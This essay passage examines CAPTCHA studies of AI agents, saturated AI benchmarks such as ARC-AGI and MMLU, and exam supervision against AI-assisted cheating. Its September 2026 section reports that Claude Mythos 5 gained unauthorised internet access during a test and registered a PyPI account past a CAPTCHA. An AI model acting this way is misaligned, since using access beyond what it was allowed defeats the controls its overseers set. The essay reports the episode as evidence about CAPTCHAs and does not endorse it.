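Whether this protects a site depends on what an attempt costs. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122 for 135 puzzles, or about $23 a puzzle and $390 for each one it solved. Gemini 3 Flash attempted 519 puzzles for $6.50, just over a cent each, so at its pass rate of 3.2% a success would cost about 40 cents. This might deter someone who wants a million spam accounts, but not someone who wants a few hundred concert tickets to resell. Liu and colleagues, who report both runs, therefore seem to overstate the expense when they conclude that automated attacks would be "financially ruinous" whatever the attacker's budget.

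The headline figure is also imprecise. GPT-5.2 was so slow, sometimes taking an hour over one step, that Liu and colleagues gave it and Claude only five puzzles per family, while the other models got the full set of 519. Each puzzle therefore counts for 20 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score in a family, and its overall score of 5.9% means it solved 8 puzzles out of 135. Its true pass rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 11%, or between 9 and 33 attempts per success.

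A score of zero on a single family is even weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on 20 of the 27 families, but a model with a 20% chance of solving each puzzle would fail all five in a family about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Claude's results show how much luck can matter. It solved 4 of the 135 puzzles in the main experiment, 2 in another that used the same browser software, and 6 with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent software. The models clearly did far worse than people, but they solved too few puzzles to be ranked against each other.

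In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash received a short hint for each puzzle family. Its overall pass rate doubled to 6.4%, almost entirely because its score on Red Dot, where the solver clicks dots as they appear, rose from 15% to 100%. A site that used only Red Dot would have no protection against a model with the hint, but a site that mixed all 27 families would lose little protection. The system should arguably be judged by the hinted scores, since the 2003 definition assumes that an attacker knows how the puzzles work.

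### Motion, icons and keyboard art

Zhang and colleagues focused on one task that machines do poorly, seeing a figure that only its movement reveals. Each puzzle is a three-second looping video full of dots. The figure may be a four-character text, a rotating object or a person performing an action. It is hard to find in any single frame, but people see it as soon as its dots move differently from those around it. The visitor chooses from six answers.

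Thirty people averaged 99.6%. Ten models using the same browser software scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, where guessing would give 16.7%. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 20.8%, when it used its built-in ability to operate a computer.

In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the moving background and left the rest of the page unchanged. GPT-5.4's score rose from 16.8% to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68.0%. The models could evidently operate the page and recognise many of the figures, so most of their difficulty was in separating a figure from its background. Scores on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, by contrast, don't show whether a model failed because it misread the picture, lost track of a step or clicked in the wrong place.

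A single motion puzzle is a flawed CAPTCHA, however, because a program guessing at random would pass one time in six, almost three times as often as GPT-5.2 passed Liu and colleagues' puzzles. Requiring three correct answers in a row would solve this. A guessing program would then pass less than 0.5% of the time, while people would still pass 98.8% of the time (0.996³ ≈ 0.988).

Song and colleagues used more familiar tasks in HLL (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), such as moving sliders, completing jigsaws and clicking icons in order. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of these on clean web pages and 79% on pages with added distracting material. It passed 62% on harder versions of five of the ten task families.

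Scores dropped much more when the site also checked whether the solver's clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt at the puzzle. On the eight families with this check, Claude fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. But Song and colleagues' main results compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how many people would also fail the check.

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) has the same problem more acutely. Chong drew strings of letters and digits as ASCII art, which forms large shapes from keyboard characters. The best model read only 0.16% of the strings correctly, the lowest machine pass rate in any of these studies. But Chong had no figures for people and assumed the strings were easy to read because they seemed so. Some were 15 characters long, and a visitor had to get every character right. Chong also expects that models would learn the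 task if trained on it, and could think of no reason it should be fundamentally hard for them.

| Study | Puzzles | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27 new families | 98.8% with a computer science background, 85.2% without | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Figures revealed by motion | 99.6% | 20.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Song and colleagues | Sliders, jigsaws, icons and similar | No figure | 90% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
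| Song and colleagues | Eight of the same families, with actions checked | No figure | 45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Chong | ASCII art | No figure | 0.16% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

All these studies tested models that were current between late 2025 and spring 2026, not successors such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The field moves so fast that people's lead over machines may not last a year. The studies also tested only general-purpose agents. A program written specifically to read Yahoo's distorted words solved them, but nobody has yet reported how well a program built for the motion puzzles or the 27 new families would do.

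### Reports from September 2026

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, had struggled with a CAPTCHA. The model had gained unauthorised access to the internet during a test and tried to register an account with PyPI, an online index of Python software (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). According to a news report quoted by Schneier (2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*), the model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly and took so long that the challenge expired.

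The episode is weaker evidence that CAPTCHAs work than the headlines implied. According to Anthropic, the model eventually registered an account. The puzzle delayed it, but site owners care mainly about whether a program gets in.

The struggle also doesn't contradict the studies in which agents pass, because a model can solve most kinds of puzzle and still get stuck on one that looks trivial. In Song and colleagues' tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 96% of the puzzles in eight of the ten families, but only 55.5% when it had to click icons in order. A single transcript can reveal such a weakness but isn't enough to calculate a pass rate.

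Schneier mentioned the story alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a satirical game by the developer Neal Agarwal, and said it was hard to know what to believe. Even if the reports are true, they are weak evidence about the gap between humans and machines. Agarwal made the levels absurd on purpose, and one of Schneier's readers commented that he couldn't get past level 4. Players can also work out some of the answers by trial and error.

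### What the puzzles cost people

People spent an average of 31 seconds on each Next-Gen CAPTCHA, but four families of puzzles took them more than a minute, and one, in which they had to find different views of the same wire frame, took two minutes. At the 31-second average, a site with a million visitors a day would take up about 8,600 hours of their time daily if each solved one puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues had warned that a CAPTCHA that takes people a long time is probably useless in practice.

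The 98.8% pass rate comes from people with a background in computer science, who had no time limit. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, each on one puzzle from every family. This group passed 85.2% of the time. The oldest participant, who was in their eighties, had the lowest score, 66.7%, while two participants aged between 10 and 20 each scored 88.9%. Eight people are too few to measure the effect of age, but the result is a reason to test more older people before putting such puzzles on a bank's website.

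Other designs have shut out people at similar rates. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, people passed 87% of the time on IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 design that hides its content in visual illusions.

Many sites have mostly human visitors, so failure rates like these can lead them to reject more people than agents. If 900 people and 100 agents each try one Next-Gen puzzle, and 85.2% of the people and 5.9% of the agents pass, the site turns away about 133 people and 94 agents.

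Repetition can improve this. If the site sets three puzzles and accepts two correct answers, and each puzzle is an independent try with pass rate p, the chance of getting in is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

People would then have a 94% chance of getting in, and agents 1%. Fewer people are wrongly rejected and fewer agents wrongly admitted, but every visitor now has to do at least two puzzles, which would take about a minute even at the computer scientists' speed. Someone who solves two-thirds of the puzzles, like the oldest participant, still has only a 74% chance of getting in.

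Giving a blind visitor three puzzles instead of one doesn't help, because all 27 Next-Gen families depend on sight. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might do badly on tests involving colour, and one of the new families requires solvers to count colours. Von Ahn's group defined a CAPTCHA as a test that a proportion α of people can pass, so with α at 95%, a CAPTCHA could meet the definition and still exclude every blind person. According to a 2022 conference paper mentioned by Live Science, people can regard CAPTCHAs as discriminating against disabled users, especially those with visual disabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but give no pass rates for disabled people.

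Sites often offer an audio puzzle as an alternative, but Chong's experiments suggest that machines may find these easier to pass. On questions about a spoken recording, with five possible answers, the best model scored 75% when the speech was clear and 48% when other conversations overlapped with it. Both rates are many times higher than those agents achieved on the new visual puzzles. A site that offers both versions is therefore no more secure than its audio puzzle, but withdrawing the audio version would exclude people who can't see. Chong points out that making the speech harder to follow would also penalise visitors listening in a second language.

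### What a pass shows

Over these generations, the skill that CAPTCHAs test has changed from reading to recognising objects, and now to tracking motion and manipulating things on a screen, but sites still conclude from a pass that the visitor is a person. A puzzle that asks visitors to find a figure among moving dots can leave out reading, because a CAPTCHA doesn't have to test a skill that is part of being human. Its designer does need the pass rates of people and of programs on the same puzzles. Liu and Zhang and their colleagues report both, so their case for their puzzles is much stronger than Chong's.

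A test meant to tell people from machines can use any skill that people perform better, but its designer has to keep measuring that difference because it can disappear. Distorted letters still measure reading as well as they did in 2003, but being able to read them no longer shows that someone is human, because that conclusion depended on what programs couldn't do at the time.

Failing a puzzle is weaker evidence that a user is a machine than passing one once was that a user is human. People's scores vary with their eyesight, age and familiarity with computers. Testing specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, because it is unrelated to whether the user is human, and more elaborate puzzles seem likely to produce more of it.

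Even a puzzle that every person passed and every program failed could let a program through, because a person can solve the puzzle for it. Teoh and colleagues mention CAPTCHA farms, where human workers solve puzzles on behalf of others. The same puzzle would also block a real customer who sends an agent to buy a train ticket. This mistake is becoming more common as people begin to use agents for errands.

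Most site owners use CAPTCHAs to prevent fake accounts, spam and mass copying, but being human has always been only a rough sign that a visitor doesn't intend to do these things. This may be the best reason to rely less on puzzles, and many sites now judge visitors partly by their devices and behaviour.

CAPTCHA designers who still use puzzles are also running out of options. They can't just make the puzzles harder, because almost everyone has to be able to solve them. Plesner told Live Science that a CAPTCHA that only someone with a PhD in mathematics could solve would not be very useful. AI benchmark designers don't have this constraint, and some have written questions that very few people can answer.

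## Replacing solved AI benchmarks with harder ones

Benchmarks often become saturated, and their builders then usually write harder ones so that they can keep comparing the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Newer benchmarks did only a little better, with 42.9% of those under two years old saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of the field that reports these figures, adds that saturation depends on which models people want to compare, not on a particular score.

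### Why 98% may be no better than 97%

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and one gets 97% right and the other 98%. The questions are a sample of those the builders could have written, so luck affects both scores. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck for a proportion p on n questions, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This comes to 0.76 percentage points for the first model and 0.63 for the second. If we treat the two errors as independent, the standard error of the difference is

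√(0.76² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.99

The models are one point apart, and the standard error of that gap is also about one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to +2.9 points, so the model that scored higher could be the worse one.

Comparing the models question by question is more precise, but five questions are still very few. In the best case for the second model, it correctly answers every question the first does, plus five more. If the models were equally good and disagreed on five questions, the same model would be right on all five one time in 16.

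More questions would help, since a one-point gap at this level becomes statistically significant at about 1,900 questions. But adding questions can't make up for mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

Harder tests help because they can spread out the models' scores, not because they reduce the standard error. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 2.2 points on 500 questions, about three times as large as at 97% or 98%. But if the same two models scored 50% and 60% on a new 500-question test, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. The builders' case for harder tests depends on that spread, and a test that is too hard won't provide it because every model will score near zero.

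Builders seldom report such calculations. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh and colleagues released GLUE, a set of nine English tasks for measuring general language understanding. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was grammatical and whether one sentence followed from another. About a year later the best system averaged 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-experts.

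Many of the same researchers then built SuperGLUE, which has eight tasks. They kept the two hardest from GLUE and chose the rest from other researchers' proposals, looking for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not. People averaged 89.8, almost 20 points more than the builders' own systems. Two systems scored above the human average in January 2021, about a year and a half after SuperGLUE's release.

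The new tasks also differed in kind. Nearly all of GLUE involved labelling a sentence or a pair of sentences, while in SuperGLUE systems also had to answer questions about whole paragraphs and work out what a pronoun referred to. A system that did better on SuperGLUE might therefore have been better at handling longer texts. The SuperGLUE paper still described the aim as general language understanding, which is plausible because GLUE had underrepresented paragraph-length text. SuperGLUE also kept two tasks from GLUE, which gave researchers a small basis for comparison.

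### From broad knowledge to rare knowledge

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, got about 44% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Several leading models now score above 90%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

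MMLU-Pro followed in 2024. Its builders removed questions that most of a group of models could answer, added harder ones that needed more reasoning, and increased the number of options from four to ten. The extra options alone lower scores. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 77.5% with four options and 73% with ten. But this effect can't exceed 15 points, the loss for a model that guesses every answer, and the builders reported drops of 16 to 33 points from MMLU. Writing out the reasoning also helped models more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, so the new test seems to require more reasoning.

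Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, is a bigger departure. MMLU asks for knowledge that a well-taught student or a working professional might have, but very few people could answer more than a handful of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to the questions, one of which asks for a translation of an ancient inscription, and the builders kept only those that leading models had failed. The builders wrote that a high score would show "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge", a claim that Branford and Kraft (2026) quote with some scepticism in *The Benchmark Trap*.

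Both kinds of knowledge are worth measuring, but the scores support different conclusions. Someone who wants a model to help with undergraduate chemistry learns more from an MMLU score, even a saturated one, than from a score on questions that only a few chemists can answer. A score of 92% on MMLU means the model can probably do this job, but it doesn't show whether a model scoring 93% would do it better.

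Replacing a benchmark can also make some models impossible to compare. According to the assessment of Indian models, developers published no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark that has also been replaced. Indian models get their strongest results on these two tests. A buyer choosing between an Indian model and GPT-5.6 may find no test that both developers report. The assessment also lists cost and marketing, along with saturation, as reasons developers can leave out a benchmark.

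### ARC-AGI, from grids to games

The third succession is the best documented because one organisation has run all of it and explained its reasons. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published a benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the benchmark to measure intelligence, which he defined as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", in the words of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series.

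The first version remained hard for AI models for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the first version's grids but had tasks designed to be "resistant to brute force", so that a program could not succeed by trying huge numbers of possible rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), its technical report, lists principles that both versions share, including that every task is unique, which makes memorising answers less useful, and that solvers need only basic notions such as counting and the persistence of objects. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) also gave a reason for making benchmarks that is unrelated to measurement, writing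 that the best ones "actively inspire research".

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the single question and answer with a collection of simple video games without instructions. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize pointed out that a grid task supplies all the necessary information at the start, so the solver never has to look for it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, players of the games have to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what counts as winning, and carry out a plan.

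ARC Prize also changed how it measured people.

| Version | What the solver does | What ARC Prize reports about people |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from coloured grids | Two people scored 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with tasks that resist brute-force search | At least two people solved every task |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | People solved every game, and ARC Prize counted their actions |

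*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task in the second version. The resulting 100% applies to the tasks as a set, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

The difference matters more for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure again means that people could finish every game. The AI figure depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a human reference. The formula squares this ratio, so a model that needs 100 actions on a level where the reference is 10 earns only 1% for that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale. By that estimate, people were still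 far ahead of machines in March, but by about half as much as the announcement suggested.

### How long the replacements lasted

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.26% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), late 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
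| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Most of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came within a year. The best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% by June 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*). Smaller systems have made progress too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public competition leaderboard for an openly available model that ran without internet access on four graphics cards. On the competition's private tasks, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

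ARC-AGI-3 was at first too hard to be much use for ranking models. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and ARC Prize learned more from 160 recordings of their games than from the difference in scores. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the adapted setup, the benchmark went from too hard for the leading models to too easy in about six months.

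FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of research-level math problems run by the research group Epoch AI, which declared it saturated after Astra's result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%. Epoch had revised the problems since 2025, so the two scores in the table come from slightly different tests. Branford and Kraft are also concerned that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation, kept this quiet until it announced o3, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The secrecy was a bad mistake because people needed to trust the benchmark. Still, OpenAI's models have since helped solve long-standing open problems, whose answers nobody could have leaked, so most of the rise in scores probably reflects better mathematical ability.

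ARC-AGI-1 is so saturated that ten entries in ARC Prize's results table tie at exactly 98.5%. The same ten score between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version separates them somewhat, but no longer very well. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists 120 tasks in the competition's evaluation set, and on a test of that size the gap between GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 92.5% is only about one standard error.

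The old version still works for weaker models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0%. A developer of small models might have good reason to keep using a benchmark that the leading companies no longer use.

### One model with two scores

The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that this was holding back GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew past 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its own brief notes.

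OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair.

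It now reports both conditions, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. Its figures for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of harness matters.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the standard harness at the highest setting. The setup can also reverse a ranking. On the standard harness, Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra (in November the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had put Fable at 79%). ARC Prize's results table has Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.72%. The setup isn't listed, but these are evidently scores with the adapter.

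The standard harness separates systems better than adapters do. Fable, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8%, are more than 30 points apart on it, but within three points of one another with adapters. Part of that spread must come from how well each model writes notes to itself, since the notes are what it keeps. ARC Prize considers this fair because it expects a future general intelligence to cope under these conditions. According to The Decoder, Chollet has similarly argued that such a system should manage without special help if ordinary people can.

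However, the comparison with people seems to me to favour using the adapter. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so a test of learning that removes this memory adds a difficulty people didn't face. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, as long as its scores aren't mixed with adapter scores. ARC Prize's table currently mixes them, listing GPT-5.6's 7.78% on the standard harness in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% with the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

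### What the shared name implies

No one has put the scores from ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 on a common scale, so they can't show how an ability has grown from one version to the next. Readers will probably assume from the names that the three benchmarks measure the same thing, like editions of an exam. The scores would then mean that o3 nearly mastered an ability in 2024 but turned out in 2025 to have hardly any of it, and that its successors mastered it twice more.

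ARC Prize can reply that it never promised such a scale. It describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. Both are parts of learning new skills efficiently, the ability Chollet set out to measure in 2019, and a broad ability may need several tests. This reply is reasonable because the earlier grid puzzles leave out exploration, and adding it makes the series cover more of that ability.

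The scores also fit the claim that the versions test different things. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling scored 2.55%. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap, but someone who knew only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would still have had little idea how the two models would do on ARC-AGI-3's games.

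It's also unclear how well models that score high on ARC-AGI-3 do on other games. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though Witness can't show what Anthropic used. Kamradt answered that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both explanations remain possible because there are so few puzzles.

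ARC Prize also says that its series of tests measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. That gap changes whenever AI improves, so the tasks have to change too, much as CAPTCHA designers had to give up distorted letters. The versions don't need a common scale for this purpose. But a score then shows how well a model does on tasks that machines found difficult when ARC Prize designed the test, and calling this a measurement of intelligence requires a further argument.

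The choice between these descriptions will become more pressing with ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, ARC Prize wants it to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns, and a system can learn efficiently without being inventive. ARC Prize will have to show that invention is part of the ability it has been measuring since 2019, or say that the series now measures something else.

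## Keeping the task and controlling how it is taken

ARC Prize has responded to each generation of AI models with new tasks. Many exam boards instead keep their questions and change where and how candidates answer them. They reason that a good question is still good after a chatbot learns to answer it. But they can no longer be sure that candidates work unaided, which is one inference in Kane's chain. If supervision restores that inference, most of the older evidence for the exam should still apply, and universities can keep comparing this year's grades with last year's. AI researchers similarly control conditions when they hide benchmark questions from developers.

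### Back to the exam room

Candidates for the LSAT, the main American test for admission to law school, could take it at home from 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. Since August 2026, nearly all of them have had to go to a centre. Krinsky announced the change in February for the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, and stressed that the test's content, structure and format would stay the same. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, 39% of the 26,559 people who took the test in August 2025, or more than 10,000, did so remotely.

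LSAC's announcement gives security as its main reason and doesn't mention AI. The background is organised cheating. LSAC had already suspended online testing in mainland China, where, Krinsky writes in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, companies selling help with cheating were becoming more aggressive. FindLaw reports that such services used software to bypass the test's security so that a stand-in could take it. Whether a candidate uses a stand-in or a chatbot, the score no longer shows the candidate's own ability, so supervision is a remedy for both.

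Krinsky also reports that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but most of the score holds, in which LSAC delays a result. If they accounted for just half of the holds, a remote candidate would have been 1.5 times as likely as one in a centre to have a score held:

(50/40) / (50/60) = 1.5

This fits the claim that home testing is less secure, but it is weak evidence because a hold is not a finding of cheating. Test centres also have weaknesses. Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility* quotes Steve Addicott of Caveon, a test security company, who says that cheating rings use hidden cameras to photograph questions in centres as well as in homes. Krinsky herself writes that testing in centres is "not a panacea".

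ACCA, a professional body for accountants, made a similar decision and did cite technology. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, it stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. Helen Brand, its chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than safeguards were improving. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes her and reports that she named AI tools as leading this change.

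The two bodies make different exceptions. LSAC lets people test remotely if they have certain medical needs or, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. ACCA allows remote exams only in countries where it has no centre. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, one ACCA student described a 280-mile round trip to sit an exam, and others said that Devon and Cornwall had no centre. The student who travelled 140 miles each way would not qualify under LSAC's distance rule either, but might qualify based on travel time.

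ACCA's exception is also awkward for its argument, since the same qualification now includes exams taken at home in some countries and in centres in others. ACCA replies that it can keep its checks on remote exams effective because there are now fewer of them. This is plausible, but employers have to trust two kinds of checks behind one certificate.

Some students told PQ Magazine that they would watch the March 2026 pass rates to see whether they fell. A fall would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that cheats had been passing at home or that honest candidates do worse after a long journey and in an unfamiliar room. Exam boards that keep the task often assume that only the first explanation matters.

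### Coursework in England

Coursework is harder to fit into an exam room than an admissions test that takes a few hours, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has begun to treat it as a separate problem. In July 2026 its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, promised that written coursework in reformed qualifications would face "far, far more scrutiny". Dyson (2026) reports in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Bauckham pointed to the law school at University College London, which was moving to more in-person assessment.

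Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, went further. Bauckham wrote that it is increasingly hard to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will "soon" propose changes to the coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications, which students usually take at 18, but it has not yet said what the changes will be. Bauckham added that some non-exam assessment is not inherently vulnerable, which makes sense for tasks such as drama performances, which a chatbot can't do for the student.

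The letter also shows that supervision has to be kept up to date. Ofqual is worried about AI-enabled wearable devices in exam halls, and expects exam boards to have trained invigilators to spot them by summer 2027. An invigilator is more likely to notice suspicious glasses than a teacher is to notice a chatbot's paragraph in an essay, but the security of the exam hall still depends on how well invigilators watch it.

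At the same time, the government wants younger pupils to spend less time in exams. The Department for Education's *Letter to Ofqual* (2026) lists shorter exams and stronger assessment of practical skills among its priorities for GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16. Ofqual (2026) has proposed limits that would cut total exam time by an average of 2.5 to 3 hours for a pupil taking eight or nine GCSEs, but it insists that a grade should mean the same as it does today. If more GCSE work moves into the exam hall because of concern about AI, it will be hard to meet all these aims.

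### Rules or structure

*Talk is cheap*, by Corbin, Dawson and Liu, argues that telling students not to use chatbots, though easier for schools, can't protect an assessment. The paper distinguishes changes to the rules, which it calls discursive, from changes to the assessment itself, which it calls structural. The success of a discursive change, according to the paper's definition as quoted by Duke Kunshan University, depends on students' "awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance".

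They give examples of discursive and structural changes in an article reprinted by Stuff. Their discursive examples are from the University of Leeds, which labels assignments red, amber or green according to how much AI students may use, and the University of Melbourne, which requires students to declare their use. Their structural examples are replacing a take-home essay with a series of writing tasks in class, so that the teacher sees the work develop, and holding a live, assessed conversation in which a student explains the choices behind a piece of code.

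In the earlier example of the hundred essays, if the board had asked each candidate to sign a declaration, the twenty who used a machine could have signed it too. Unless the declaration had shamed some of them into writing their own essays, the share of high marks that reflected the candidate's own skill would have stayed at 43%.

*Talk is cheap* makes a conceptual argument and doesn't test the two kinds of change against each other. Experience at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives it some support. The conference restricted AI-generated writing in its 2026 track for position papers, and so many submissions appeared to break the rules that it concluded "relying on author declarations is insufficient" (NeurIPS, 2026). The people submitting were professional researchers putting their names to their work, so there is little reason to expect students to comply more often.

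Carrigan (2026) objects that Corbin and colleagues undervalue rules. Clear rules get teachers and students talking about AI, let shared standards develop, and make it possible to handle misconduct more precisely. Corbin and colleagues answer that time spent on rules is time teachers can't spend redesigning assessments. I think both sides have a point. Rules can improve how students behave and make punishment fairer, but an examiner still has to know who wrote an essay. Heavy penalties don't solve this either. Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reports that students in England could lose a whole A level or GCSE for undisclosed use of AI in coursework. But a board can impose that penalty only when it can prove the offence, which is getting harder, according to Bauckham's letter.

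### What supervision leaves out

An exam board that moves coursework into an exam hall changes the task, because some skills take weeks to show. A student writing a long history essay has to find sources, discover that some are useless and perhaps abandon the original question. A three-hour exam can test knowledge of the period and the ability to argue under pressure, but it leaves out most of this work.

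Those who favour supervision reply that the exam should be compared with coursework as it is now, and coursework that a chatbot may have written doesn't measure research skill reliably either. An essay's realism is of little use if the examiner can't tell whose research it shows. This argument is convincing where dishonest help is common and the grade matters a lot, but less so for a small class whose teacher has watched the essays develop all term.

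Corbin and colleagues' examples suggest a compromise, in which students still do long projects but teachers supervise parts of them or question students afterwards. The main drawback is time. If one lecturer talks to each of 150 students for 15 minutes, the conversations take 37.5 hours, about a working week. They also bring back the problem of nervous speakers. Still, adding a short conversation to a long essay loses less than replacing the essay with a short exam.

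Requiring candidates to test in person also excludes some of them. Ms. JD argues that without the remote LSAT, many candidates far from a test centre would have put off their application for a year. LSAC has responded with exceptions and extra places, but a candidate who lives two and a half hours away now loses most of a day.

### A video with every paper

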